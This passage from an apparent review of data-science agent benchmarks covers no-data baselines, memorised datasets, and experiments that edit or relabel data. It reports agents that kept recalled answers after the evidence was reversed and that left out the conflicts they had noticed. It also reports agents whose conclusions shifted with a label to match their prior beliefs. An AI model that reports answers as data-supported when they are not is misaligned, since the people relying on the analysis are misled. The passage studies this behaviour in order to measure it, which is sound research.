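The agent can therefore answer about 40 questions from knowledge or clues, and the other 15 correct answers are lucky guesses. This estimate is rough because an agent that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time.

Luck matters more in small benchmarks. On 20 four-option questions, an agent that guesses at random gets 5 right on average but has about a 4% chance of getting 9 or more. If "yes" is the correct answer to 70% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions, an agent can score 70% on them by always answering yes, so the evaluator should compare the agent's score without the data with 70% instead of 50%.

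A no-data run can also underestimate how much memory helps in an ordinary run, because an agent may recognise a study only after it opens the file and sees the column names.

### Three benchmarks without their files

Nie and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks with and without the data files. Without the files, performance fell by 40.5% on QRData, by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, whose questions come from published research, and by 86.8% on DAEval, a set of short questions about tables. These appear to be relative falls. If so, an agent that scored 60% on QRData with the files would still score about 36% without them.

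The answer format probably explains part of the difference. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, where guessing limits how far a score can fall. If an agent scored 80% on four-option questions with the files and guessed at random without them, its score would drop to about 25%, a relative fall of only 69%. DAEval often asks for exact values, such as a row count and a median, which are much harder to guess.

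*LongDS-Bench* (2026) shows that models may be unable to answer questions from memory even when the data are familiar. Its tasks use public Kaggle datasets and analysis notebooks, which models may have been trained on. But the questions change the original analyses, for example by moving a cutoff and later restoring it, and the answers have several numerical parts, such as a ranked list with a score for each entry. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5% with the data and 1.7% without them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 32.0% and 1.2%.

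### DSGym's filter

Nie and colleagues also used no-data runs to filter the questions in the benchmarks they brought into DSGym. After reviewing the questions by hand for errors, they gave the remaining ones to five leading models without the files and dropped every question that at least three of the models answered correctly. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) applies a similar rule to search agents, dropping questions that the agents can answer within three attempts without searching.

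The scores that Nie and colleagues report imply that 251 of QRData's 411 questions and 181 of DAEval's 257 remained after the error review and the no-data filter. Together, the two steps removed about 39% of QRData and 30% of DAEval. Agents could answer few DAEval questions without the files, so the error review probably accounts for most of the questions removed from that benchmark.

Applying the filter to the QRData questions that had passed the error review lowered every model's accuracy, by up to about 21% in relative terms. Smaller models with downloadable weights lost the most. This drop is not a reliable measure of how much of the score came from shortcuts, because questions that models can answer without the data are often easy with the data too. For example, if an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including all 30 that the filter removes, its score falls from 80% to 71%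 (50 out of 70), even if it carefully analysed the data for every question.

The filter also makes mistakes by chance. If five models guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.25)^j(0.75)^{5-j} \approx 0.10$$

So lucky guesses would cause the filter to drop about one in ten four-option questions that require the data, and half of the yes-or-no questions that do. The filter would also keep about two in three numerical questions that each model has a 40% chance of answering correctly without the data. These figures assume that the models guess independently, but models trained on similar text often make the same guess.

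A filtered benchmark also becomes outdated. A newer model's training data may include a paper that none of the five models were trained on, or the benchmark itself, which is public. Evaluators could repeat the filter with each new generation of models, but the benchmark would shrink and scores from different years would cover different questions. They could instead keep every question and publish each agent's no-data score beside its ordinary score.

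A more basic problem is that the filter tends to remove questions on which general knowledge and the data agree. If a table shows that smokers have more lung disease, most models can give the right answer without opening it, so the filter drops that question and keeps those with surprising or arbitrary answers. Yet much real analysis confirms what people expected, and knowing what to expect helps an analyst notice a miscoded column. Agents get less credit for such knowledge on a filtered benchmark, which may even favour agents with less of it.

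Finally, a question passing the filter doesn't prove that an agent used the data to answer it. Two of the five models may have answered it without the files, and the agent being tested may use a different model. Zhang and Li point out that comparing accuracy with and without data shows how much the data help on average, but not where any particular correct answer came from.

### Memorised tables

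Some models have memorised parts of well-known datasets. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tested this by showing language models part of a data file and asking them to complete it. The models could often fill in rows or missing values from Iris, Wine, Kaggle's Titanic passenger list and a diabetes dataset. For Adult, a table of census records, they could continue the first rows of the file but failed the other tests. A model cannot consistently reproduce random values it has never seen, so success is strong evidence of memorisation. Failure is weaker evidence that the data was not memorised, because a model may have memorised rows that it does not reproduce when prompted.

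In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used an easier test than exact recall. They hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to choose the missing values from five options. In a separate test, the model had to pick the one real row out of five. On the Adult dataset, none of the models tested for exact recall reproduced any of 250 rows, but all six models in the final comparison did better than chance on the multiple-choice tests. Silvestri and colleagues found similar signs of contamination for Titanic, Iris and a credit-card dataset, generally stronger in larger models. They found none for four other public datasets or for a synthetic one.

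The researchers also changed the tables to learn what kind of knowledge the models were using. In one version, they resampled each column separately, which kept common values common but broke up the real rows. The models still did fairly well on Titanic. When the researchers instead replaced the column names and categories with codes, accuracy fell substantially. This suggests that the models relied partly on the meaning of the labels, partly on knowing which values were common, and partly on any passengers they remembered.

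Silvestri and colleagues count any result clearly above chance on the original table as contamination, which seems too broad. The Adult dataset has a column that identifies some people as husbands, and a model can guess that a husband is married without having seen the table. They consider the evidence stronger if a model also beats baselines that guess from how common each value is, but inferring that husbands are married would beat those baselines too. They also don't measure how much contamination raises scores on ordinary tasks.

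Evaluators still use these datasets. Titanic is one of the 38 easier prediction tasks in DSGym. Papers on language models for tables often test on Titanic, Adult and other famous datasets, but *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one such paper that explicitly addressed contamination.

### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can try to make knowledge less useful, or measure how much it contributes.

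| Remedy | What it does | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Prevents recall of the dataset and its results | General knowledge, if the labels are realistic | The data contain only the complications their designer included |
| Unpublished or recent data | Prevents recall until the data enter training | General knowledge and clues in the question | Suitable data are scarce and soon become outdated |
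| Renamed variables | Hides the subject and makes the dataset harder to recognise | Distinctive values and clues in the question | The agent loses knowledge that a good analyst would use |
| Shuffled data as a comparison | Measures how often agents give the original answer without the evidence for it | All prior knowledge | Extra runs, and a result that holds only on average |

Synthetic data can make analytical skill matter more. Zhang and Li used four synthetic genetics problems in which agents had little to recall from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. Zhang and Li conclude that the main limit was the precision of the analysis. But realistic labels, such as "alcohol" in Yang's health records, can let agents use prior knowledge again.

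Recent data are hard to collect in large enough numbers. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 data-science programming tasks based on questions from Stack Overflow, but only 96 of those questions are from after June 2024. The average pass rate was slightly lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With 96 tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance could explain both changes. June 2024 is also a poor cutoff for models released in 2026, whose training data may include later posts.

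*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, tested for contamination by comparing tasks of similar difficulty, using each model's own knowledge cutoff. It found no strong sign of contamination, but the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites, and that even benchmarks with restricted access can reach training data indirectly.

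Renaming variables can work well when agents rely mostly on the names to answer without the data. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes, accuracy without the data fell close to chance on the gene questions. But an analyst who sees a column called "f7" instead of "clinic visits during follow-up" cannot tell whether adjusting for it is a mistake. A codebook like Yang's, which lists when each measurement was taken, can restore some of this information without revealing the subject.

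Shuffling keeps the files and their column names but breaks the relationship the question is about. In the acupuncture trial, an evaluator could randomly reassign outcomes to patients, so any remaining difference between the groups would be due to chance. If agents still chose the treatment group far more often than the shuffled tables supported, the evaluator would know that something other than the data was influencing them. Unlike a no-data run, this test also catches agents that remember the published result only after opening the file. It works best if agents can answer that there is no clear difference, because otherwise even an agent that follows the data has to guess.

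## Editing the data to see whether the answer follows

Shuffling a table shows how often agents answer without evidence, but only on average across questions. To judge each question separately, Zhang and Li made three edited versions of its data and ran the same agents on all of them. One version keeps the evidence for the correct answer, one removes it, and one reverses it so that the data support a different answer. An agent that works from the data should keep its answer when the evidence is intact, respond differently when it is missing, and switch answers when it is reversed.

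### Questions that the data can decide

Most of the questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark built on single-cell gene activity data. In *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe giving 41 published studies to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and having it turn the studies' conclusions into 193 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o could choose conclusions that came directly from the data or ones that also relied on outside knowledge. One question explicitly asks for an answer based on both the data and outside knowledge, so an agent could analyse its file perfectly and still need outside knowledge to answer.

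Zhang and Li looked for questions that a single statistic, calculated from the supplied files, could settle. Only 22 of the 193 qualified. This is a strict requirement, and a longer analysis might settle some of the other 171. But even among the 22, the data did not support the benchmark's own answer in four cases:

- ACE2, the gene in one question, was equally active in two types of lung cell, so the data could not choose between them.
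- The files for another question did not contain the gene APOA4 at all.
- OLIG1 marked a type of brain cell more strongly than BCAN, the gene in the answer key.
- The activity of ISG15 fell more than that of IFNG, again the gene in the key.

Zhang and Li dropped these four, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

The 18 questions may be unusually easy to answer from memory, because a question that one statistic can settle, such as which gene marks a well-known cell type, is also likely to be in a textbook. Zhang and Li's Claude agents got 83% of the 18 right, whereas in *HeurekaBench* (2026), a competing benchmark, GPT-5 got 53% of BAISBench's questions right without any data. The gap may also exist because newer models know more. GPT-5 got only 35% of *HeurekaBench*'s own questions right without data, and *HeurekaBench* had checked the findings behind those questions by running code.

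### The edits and the reference statistic

For each question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic in advance, a simple calculation that picks out the answer the data support. They recalculated it on every edited file. It had to give the original answer where they had kept the evidence, no answer where they had removed it, and the intended new answer where they had reversed it. Without this check, an evaluator could conclude that an agent had ignored a change in the evidence when the edit had failed to make one.

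They changed the file without changing the evidence by shuffling the order of the cells and genes and replacing the names of cells and donors with codes. The other edits depended on the type of question. The table gives typical examples, with the share of Claude runs that followed the reversed evidence.

| What the question asks | Questions | Removing the evidence | Reversing the evidence | Runs that followed the reversal |
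|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cell type is most common | 4 | Make the options equally common | Discard many cells of the leading type | 67% |
| How the mix of cells differs between groups | 3 | Delete one of the groups | Discard cells of the types that differed | 67% |
| Which cell type a gene is active in | 3 | Delete the gene | Exchange its values between two cell types | 81% |
| Which gene marks a cell type | 6 | Delete the gene | Swap its values with another gene's | 59% |
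| Which gene changes with disease or mutation | 2 | Delete one of the groups | Swap the values of two genes | 17% |

Every version, including the original, then went through the canonical writer, so that leftover summaries or compressed-file headers would not reveal an edit.

### One question from start to finish

*Single nucleus and spatial transcriptomic profiling of human healthy hamstring tendon* (Mimpen, Ramos-Mucci and colleagues, 2022) measured gene activity in 10,533 cell nuclei from four healthy donors and found 12 types of cell, including endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. In the BAISBench question, the agent must choose which gene served as the marker for endothelial cells from PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer key lists PECAM1, a standard endothelial marker. The other options are well-known markers of other cells, such as PAX7 for muscle stem cells.

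For each gene $g$, the reference statistic is

$$d_g = \bar{y}_{g,\,\mathrm{endothelial}} - \bar{y}_{g,\,\mathrm{other}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the gene's average activity, on a logarithmic scale, in endothelial cells or in all the others. The data support the gene with the largest difference. In the original file that is PECAM1.

To remove the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the correct gene, from the file, so the statistic has no value for it. To reverse the evidence, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which gives PAX7 the largest difference.

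They ran each agent on every version, usually three times, which gave 16 sets of runs for this question. The original file and the version that kept the evidence share a column because every agent chose PECAM1 on both.

| Model and harness | Sets of runs | Original, and evidence kept | Evidence removed | Evidence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 |
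| GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PECAM1 |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PECAM1 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PECAM1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PECAM1 |
| Sonnet 5, Biomni | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with "partial" support | PECAM1 |

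### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of sets in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, responds when the evidence is missing and follows the evidence when it is reversed. In slightly simplified notation, for $N$ sets of runs,

$$\mathrm{EGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a_j(E) = c^*\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{agent responds to } E_{\mathrm{rem}}\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[a_j(E_{\mathrm{rev}}) = c'\right]$$

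Here $a_j(E)$ is the answer on the original data and $c^*$ is the answer key. $E_{\mathrm{rem}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{rev}}$ are the versions with the evidence removed and reversed, and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. Each bracket counts as 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a set earns credit only if all three statements are true. An agent "responds" to missing evidence if it changes its answer or reports that the data are insufficient to answer the question. In a stricter version of the measure, only the report counts as a response.

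Ordinary accuracy uses only the first bracket and is 16/16 on the PECAM1 question. Five of the 16 sets switch to PAX7 when the evidence is reversed. Of those five, only three, all Haiku's, also respond to the missing gene, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16.

That result depends on how the measure treats "partial" support. Opus noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it by elimination. The measure does not count this as a response because Opus said that the data partially supported its answer. That description is defensible, since the other three genes are still in the file and an agent can check that none of them marks endothelial cells. If "partial" counted as a response, all 16 sets would pass that part of the test, and evidence-grounded accuracy would be 5/16.

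The edits also let Zhang and Li sort correct answers by the route that probably led to them:

- **Derived:** the agent responds to missing evidence and follows reversed evidence. This fits Haiku's three sets.
- **Reached by elimination:** the agent keeps its answer without a warning when the evidence is missing, but follows the reversal. Two of GPT-5.6-Terra's sets fit this pattern.
- **Recalled:** the agent keeps its answer in both cases. The remaining 11 sets fit this pattern.

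An agent can also respond when evidence is missing but fail to follow the reversal, although none did so on this question. These labels describe whether and how answers change when the data change. Zhang and Li acknowledge that they did not observe an agent remembering anything.

Inconsistency can also lower the measure, because the answers in a set come from separate sessions and an agent may behave differently in each. Suppose an agent always answers correctly on the original data, but responds to missing evidence in only two sessions out of three and follows reversed evidence equally often. Its expected evidence-grounded accuracy is then $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 44%, even though it uses the data in most sessions.

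### What happened on the 18 questions

Zhang and Li tested five models in three harnesses. Biomni had one run per question on each version, and the other agents had three.

| Model and harness | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
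| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5, Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Together, the three models in Claude Code had 95% accuracy with data but an evidence-grounded accuracy of 41%. About one in five of their correct answers fit the elimination pattern, and a similar share fit the recall pattern.

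Random variation does not explain the changes between versions. When Zhang and Li shuffled and renamed things without changing the evidence, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as in repeated runs on identical data.

With the evidence removed, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs they reported that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still chose the answer in the answer key, because the questions required them to pick an option.

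Reversing the evidence is a clearer test because the data then support one of the other options. The agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Two of the 18 questions have a second defensible analysis that could lead a careful agent to a different answer, but excluding those questions raises the 61% only to 65%.

The least accurate model, Haiku, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet and GPT-5.6-Sol answered everything correctly but had some of the lowest. With only six agents, the negative relationship between the two measures is not statistically significant, so it does not establish that models rely on the data less as they learn more. Part of Haiku's lead also comes from cases where evidence was missing and it changed its answer without reporting the problem. Under the strict version of evidence-grounded accuracy, every agent scores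 between 17% and 28%, though the ranking is still roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent that ignores reversed evidence may lack the skill to find it in the data, or it may find it but answer from prior knowledge anyway. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced each gene name with a code, using the same code in the data, the question, the options and the background text. PECAM1, for example, might become "G21386" throughout. They also deleted the columns of standard gene identifiers so that an agent couldn't use them to recover the names. The reference statistic still gave the same option on every file.

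| Claude agents on ten questions | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after evidence was removed | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The jump from 58% to 93% is the study's strongest result. The agents could do the analysis, because they did it when the genes had meaningless names. The results changed in the same way for both GPT models.

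Even with the codes, the models recognised one study from its background text and remembered its main finding, but the effect on reversed evidence is slightly larger when the question about that study is excluded. The 27% is an average of very different results, with Opus at 40%, Sonnet at 37% and Haiku at 3%. Since a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time, Haiku may often have declined to guess.

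Another comparison fits less well with the idea that prior knowledge overrides the data. If it does, agents should follow reversed evidence less often on questions they can answer without data. On the full set of 18, they followed it in 62% of runs where the matching answer without data was correct and in 57% of the others. The experiment that changes only the names is better evidence, because questions differ in many ways besides familiarity. But replacing names with codes also hides useful clues about what a gene does, and Zhang and Li accept that prior knowledge may not be the only explanation.

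Coded names helped less when one gene's data had been removed. The agents checked the other three genes, found that none fitted and chose the missing one. One agent explained that this gene "is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination". Because the names were coded, the agent could not have relied on prior knowledge of the gene. It inferred the answer from the remaining data and the rule that one option had to be right.

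### Synthetic genetics problems

The four synthetic problems reduce the role of memory in a different way. They come from *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark of 129 simulated problems built at OpenAI. In each problem, the agent gets messy data and must calculate a quantity with little advice on how to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems. Li and Ho found that models often identify a warning sign in the data but do not change their analysis to deal with it, much as agents on the single-cell questions reported missing evidence and answered anyway.

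Zhang and Li could use only four of the ten public problems, because they needed edits whose effect on the true answer was known exactly. One problem compares how strongly two distant stretches of DNA touch each other in cases and in controls. The true difference is 2.40, so swapping the groups makes it −2.40. Opus estimated 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the swapped data. Both answers were too far from the true values to pass, but the swap reversed the sign of Opus's estimate and left its size unchanged, as it should have.

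In 53% of runs across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed along with the correct answer. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents responded to the reversals about as well as they could, given how inconsistent they were. Zhang and Li did not calculate evidence-grounded accuracy here.

The results of removing the evidence are harder to interpret when the answer is a number. On two problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the data so that the genetic signal disappeared. The agents fitted a model and reported finding no effect, but never reported that the data could not support an answer. Their conclusion would be sensible for an analyst who did not know about the shuffling.

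### An option for insufficient data

A real analyst can say that the provided data are insufficient to answer a question, but BAISBench does not include that choice. Zhang and Li therefore added it and ran the Claude agents again.

| Version of the data | Chose "insufficient" | Credit for the original answer, without the option | Credit for the original answer, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
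| Original | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Evidence removed | 57% | 77% | 31% |
| Evidence reversed | 6% | 30% | 21% |

Letting agents answer "insufficient" more than halved the credit they earned when the evidence was missing, and it did no harm on intact data. In one case, Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from a file on airway cells. Sonnet reported that the gene was absent but still gave the original answer, as "a low-confidence extrapolation". It chose "insufficient" when that option was available.

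In the main experiment, agents could report insufficient data in a separate field beside their answer, and they did so in 35% of runs where evidence was missing. They reported it far more often when it was one of the listed answers. With that option added, ruling out three genes no longer proves that the fourth is correct, but agents still used elimination on questions about marker genes.

The option to answer "insufficient" made little difference when the evidence was reversed. This is the right result, because the reversed file supports an answer and "insufficient" would be wrong. An agent that keeps its original answer in this case needs to pay more attention to the data or explain why it distrusts them.

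### When an agent should distrust the data

A biologist who found that PAX7 marked blood vessel cells would probably suspect an error in the data before concluding that the textbook was wrong. Errors in biological datasets are common enough to justify some suspicion. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) compared the recorded sex of tissue donors with the activity of sex-specific genes and found apparent labelling mistakes in 46% of the datasets they examined. A later analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, estimates that 2% of human samples have the wrong sex label and that 52% of studies contain at least one such sample.

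These are errors in sample labels, and neither analysis measures how often two genes are swapped across a whole file. But a scientist can suspect a swap even if swaps are rare. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a swap and a 1 in 100,000 chance that tendon blood vessels really do express PAX7 instead of PECAM1. After seeing the reversed data, the analyst should consider a swap ten times as likely as a biological discovery. The best answer would still be PECAM1, with a warning that the two genes may be swapped in the file.

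Some agents did reason this way. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. When Zhang and Li moved its activity from rods to cones in the data, Sonnet found the contradiction, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology.

Zhang and Li reply that this was not typical, since most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, which is only slightly more than the 61% they followed overall. The results by type of question also support their reply. Agents followed reversals most often when a gene had moved to a different cell type, which should often look stranger than a change in proportions, though there were only three such questions.

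The reply is a good argument against the claim that the agents were acting as sceptical scientists, because a sceptical scientist would report the problem. It is weaker evidence that the agents failed to notice a problem. They reported full support from the data in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal. Many agents apparently noticed a mismatch and left it out of their explanation.

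The experiment with coded names does not show whether keeping the original answer was a mistake. An agent that recites what it knows regardless of the data would follow the data more often without the names. So would an agent that reasonably doubts data contradicting what it knows, because it has no reason to doubt that "G21386" marks blood vessels.

The wording of the question also matters. The PECAM1 question is about which marker *was* used, and editing a copy of the file does not change which marker Mimpen and colleagues chose. An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by asking which gene is most specific to endothelial cells in the supplied file. An agent that still answered PECAM1 after the swap would then be wrong, even if it suspected that the file had been edited.

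### How far 18 questions go

The study is small because Zhang and Li built and checked each edit by hand, and every version needed new runs. The estimates for single models are therefore imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of runs that followed reversed evidence is 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku. The study provides good evidence that agents often keep an answer after the data stop supporting it, but much weaker evidence about which model does this most often.

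The 18 questions also come from one area of biology and one benchmark, whose questions a model wrote from published papers. The 41% figure might be quite different for questions about sales records or a company's private data, where the tested model can recall less from training.

Related tests suggest that the problem extends beyond these questions. One task in *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) swapped two labels in a single-cell dataset, one for single cells and one for clusters containing tumour cells, but left the gene measurements unchanged. Many models changed the result back to match the expected biology, or followed the data only partly and then overgeneralised. *scBench-Long* gives no count of these failures. Swapping labels is also a different test from swapping measurements, because the gene measurements still describe the real cells and might give a careful agent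 good reasons to correct the labels.

Outside biology, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, altered a football database, for example by giving countries the wrong capitals and clubs the wrong stadiums. They wrote 214 pairs of matching questions about the real and altered tables. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied tables, so distrusting the data did not justify a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up a value in one table. Its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on the altered data when it had to connect several tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to compare, count or put events in order.

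This pattern suggests that models rely more on memory as the analysis gets harder. But Wang and Liu tested language models that answered directly from tables in the prompt. An agent that could write code would probably find the connected tables easier, so it might rely less on memory.

Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, got a more encouraging result with a system that looks for patterns in wildlife records. They reversed five well-known ecological patterns. For instance, fungi normally peak in autumn, so they moved 70% of fungus sightings into spring. The system still proposed many hypotheses from prior knowledge, but it could accept one only if a statistical test supported it both on the data used to develop the test and on separate data reserved for checking. The hypotheses that passed matched the altered records.

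The model's knowledge influenced what the system looked for, but the system could report only what the test results supported. The agents in Zhang and Li's study had no such requirement, so they could run a calculation, read a result that favoured PAX7 and still report PECAM1.

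## The same numbers under different labels

Yang keeps the data fixed and changes only the name of the thing being measured to see whether the answer stays the same, whereas Zhang and Li changed the data to see whether the answer would change too. If agents get identical numbers under two names and their conclusions differ by more than chance, the difference must come from the associations the model has learned for those names.

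### One table, three names

The medical task labels the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination, "Exposure X" or regular alcohol use, while every number in the data stays the same. The label changes in the prompt, the codebook, the column headings and the file of task details. A column that records intensity from 0 to 3 becomes the number of vaccine doses or the number of drinks per day.

Yang built two other tasks in the same way:

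- **Election fraud:** The agent gets returns from about 12,000 to 16,000 polling units in the United States, Country X or Venezuela. It must estimate how much fraud added to the winner's margin and decide whether this exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The true figure is about 0.9 points, but some defensible methods give less than 0.5.
- **Geopolitical forecasting:** The agent gets 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs about an attack in 2028. The attack is by China on Taiwan, State A on State B, or Turkey on Cyprus. The true probability of decisive success is 0.58, but the sources fall on both sides of 0.5, so the answer depends on how the agent weighs them.

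Yang generated ten datasets for each of three tasks and tested four agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent had five runs on every dataset under each of three labels, for a total of 1,800 runs. Each percentage below for one agent under one label on one task is therefore based on 50 runs.

### How Yang measured the agents' beliefs

An evaluator has to know an agent's existing beliefs before saying that a label pushes the agent towards them. Yang measured these beliefs separately, without showing the agents any data. In the medical domain, the agent compared claims such as "Regular alcohol use increases the risk of pharyngeal cancer" two at a time and chose the more likely one. Yang presented each of the three pairs of claims in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three wordings of the claims, which gives 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons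 per domain.

A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score $\theta$ for each claim. The probability that the agent chooses claim $j$ over claim $k$ is

$$\Pr(j \succ k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

If two claims have the same score, the agent chooses each half the time. If one claim's score is higher by 1, the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. When an agent always prefers the same claim, the model would make the gap between the scores infinite, so Yang adds half a win to each claim in every pair.

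All four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of the cancer and vaccination as the least likely. They also all considered fraud more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. The only departure from the expected order was in geopolitics, where GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed states last.

These scores measure how consistently an agent ranks the claims, which may differ from how strongly it believes them. An agent that gives the same ranking every time gets a gap of about 8 between the top and bottom claims, whether it thinks alcohol is a thousand times more likely than vaccination to cause the cancer or only slightly more likely. The scores are good evidence about the direction of an agent's beliefs, but we can't use them to calculate how far those beliefs should move its conclusions.

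### How adjusting for clinic visits can hide an effect

In the medical data, the exposure has a true harmful effect, but the estimated effect largely disappears if the agent adjusts for clinic visits and medication recorded after the exposure.

A hypothetical population has 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people. The exposure damages the throat, and the damage both sends people to the clinic and raises their risk of cancer. As a result, 60% of the exposed people become frequent visitors, compared with 20% of the unexposed. The risk of cancer is 10% among frequent visitors and 2% among everyone else.

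| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors | 60 cases in 600 people | 20 cases in 200 people |
| Everyone else | 8 cases in 400 people | 16 cases in 800 people |
| Total | 68 cases in 1,000 people | 36 cases in 1,000 people |

The odds ratio for the whole group is

$$\frac{68/932}{36/964} \approx 1.95$$

Among frequent visitors, however, exposed and unexposed people have the same 10% risk, so the odds ratio is 1, as it is among everyone else. An analyst who adjusts for visits compares people within these groups and finds no effect. The adjustment hides the harm because the exposure made 400 more people frequent visitors, and their higher risk accounts for all 32 extra cases.

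The same table could also arise if the exposure were harmless. Suppose the frequent visitors were already ill before the exposure, and ill people were more likely to be exposed. Visits would then be a confounder, adjusting for them would be correct, and the right odds ratio would be 1. The counts are the same either way, so the analyst has to know whether the visits or the exposure came first, which Yang's codebook states.

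Epidemiologists call a variable on the path from exposure to disease a mediator. Adjusting for a mediator biases the estimate of the exposure's total effect, and the size of the bias depends on how strongly the mediator is linked to the exposure and to the disease. In simulations for *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect*, the bias varied more with the mediator's link to the exposure than with its link to the disease.

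Human researchers often make this kind of mistake. *Not always towards the null* cites a review of studies of multiple risk factors, about seven in ten of which adjusted for all the factors at once. This risks adjusting for some factors that the others caused.

### What the agents concluded

Three of the four agents answered "yes, the exposure affects the disease" far more often when the exposure was alcohol than when it was vaccination. The table also shows how often each agent's preferred statistical model included the follow-up visits or medication.

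| Agent | Gap in "yes" answers, alcohol minus vaccine | Preferred a post-exposure model, alcohol | Preferred a post-exposure model, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 6% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0% | 0% |

Claude nearly always chose a model that kept the harmful effect when the exposure was labeled alcohol, but usually chose one that removed the effect when the same column was labeled vaccination.

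That explanation doesn't fit Gemini. Its 70-point gap means it answered "no" in at least 70% of its vaccine runs, but it preferred a post-exposure model in only 8%. So in at least 62% of the vaccine runs, Gemini chose a model without the follow-up variables and still answered "no". In many of these, it probably found a raised odds ratio and dismissed it.

GLM-5.2 made the mistake under both labels. It preferred a post-exposure model in 40% of its alcohol runs but answered "yes" in all of them, so either the adjustment left enough of an effect to support that answer or GLM relied on something else. Under the vaccine label, it answered "yes" in 12% of runs.

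Agents' estimates also changed with the label in the election and geopolitical tasks. They reported larger fraud margins for Venezuela than for the United States, and higher chances of success for Turkey than for China. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers hardly changed with the label in the geopolitical task, but in the election task both its answers and its estimates moved towards its prior beliefs.

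Across all twelve combinations of agent and domain, Yang also found that an agent's conclusions tended to differ more between two labels when its belief scores for the matching claims were further apart. But twelve points is a small sample, and the domains differ in their data as well as in the strength of the beliefs.

### Two explanations for the same answer

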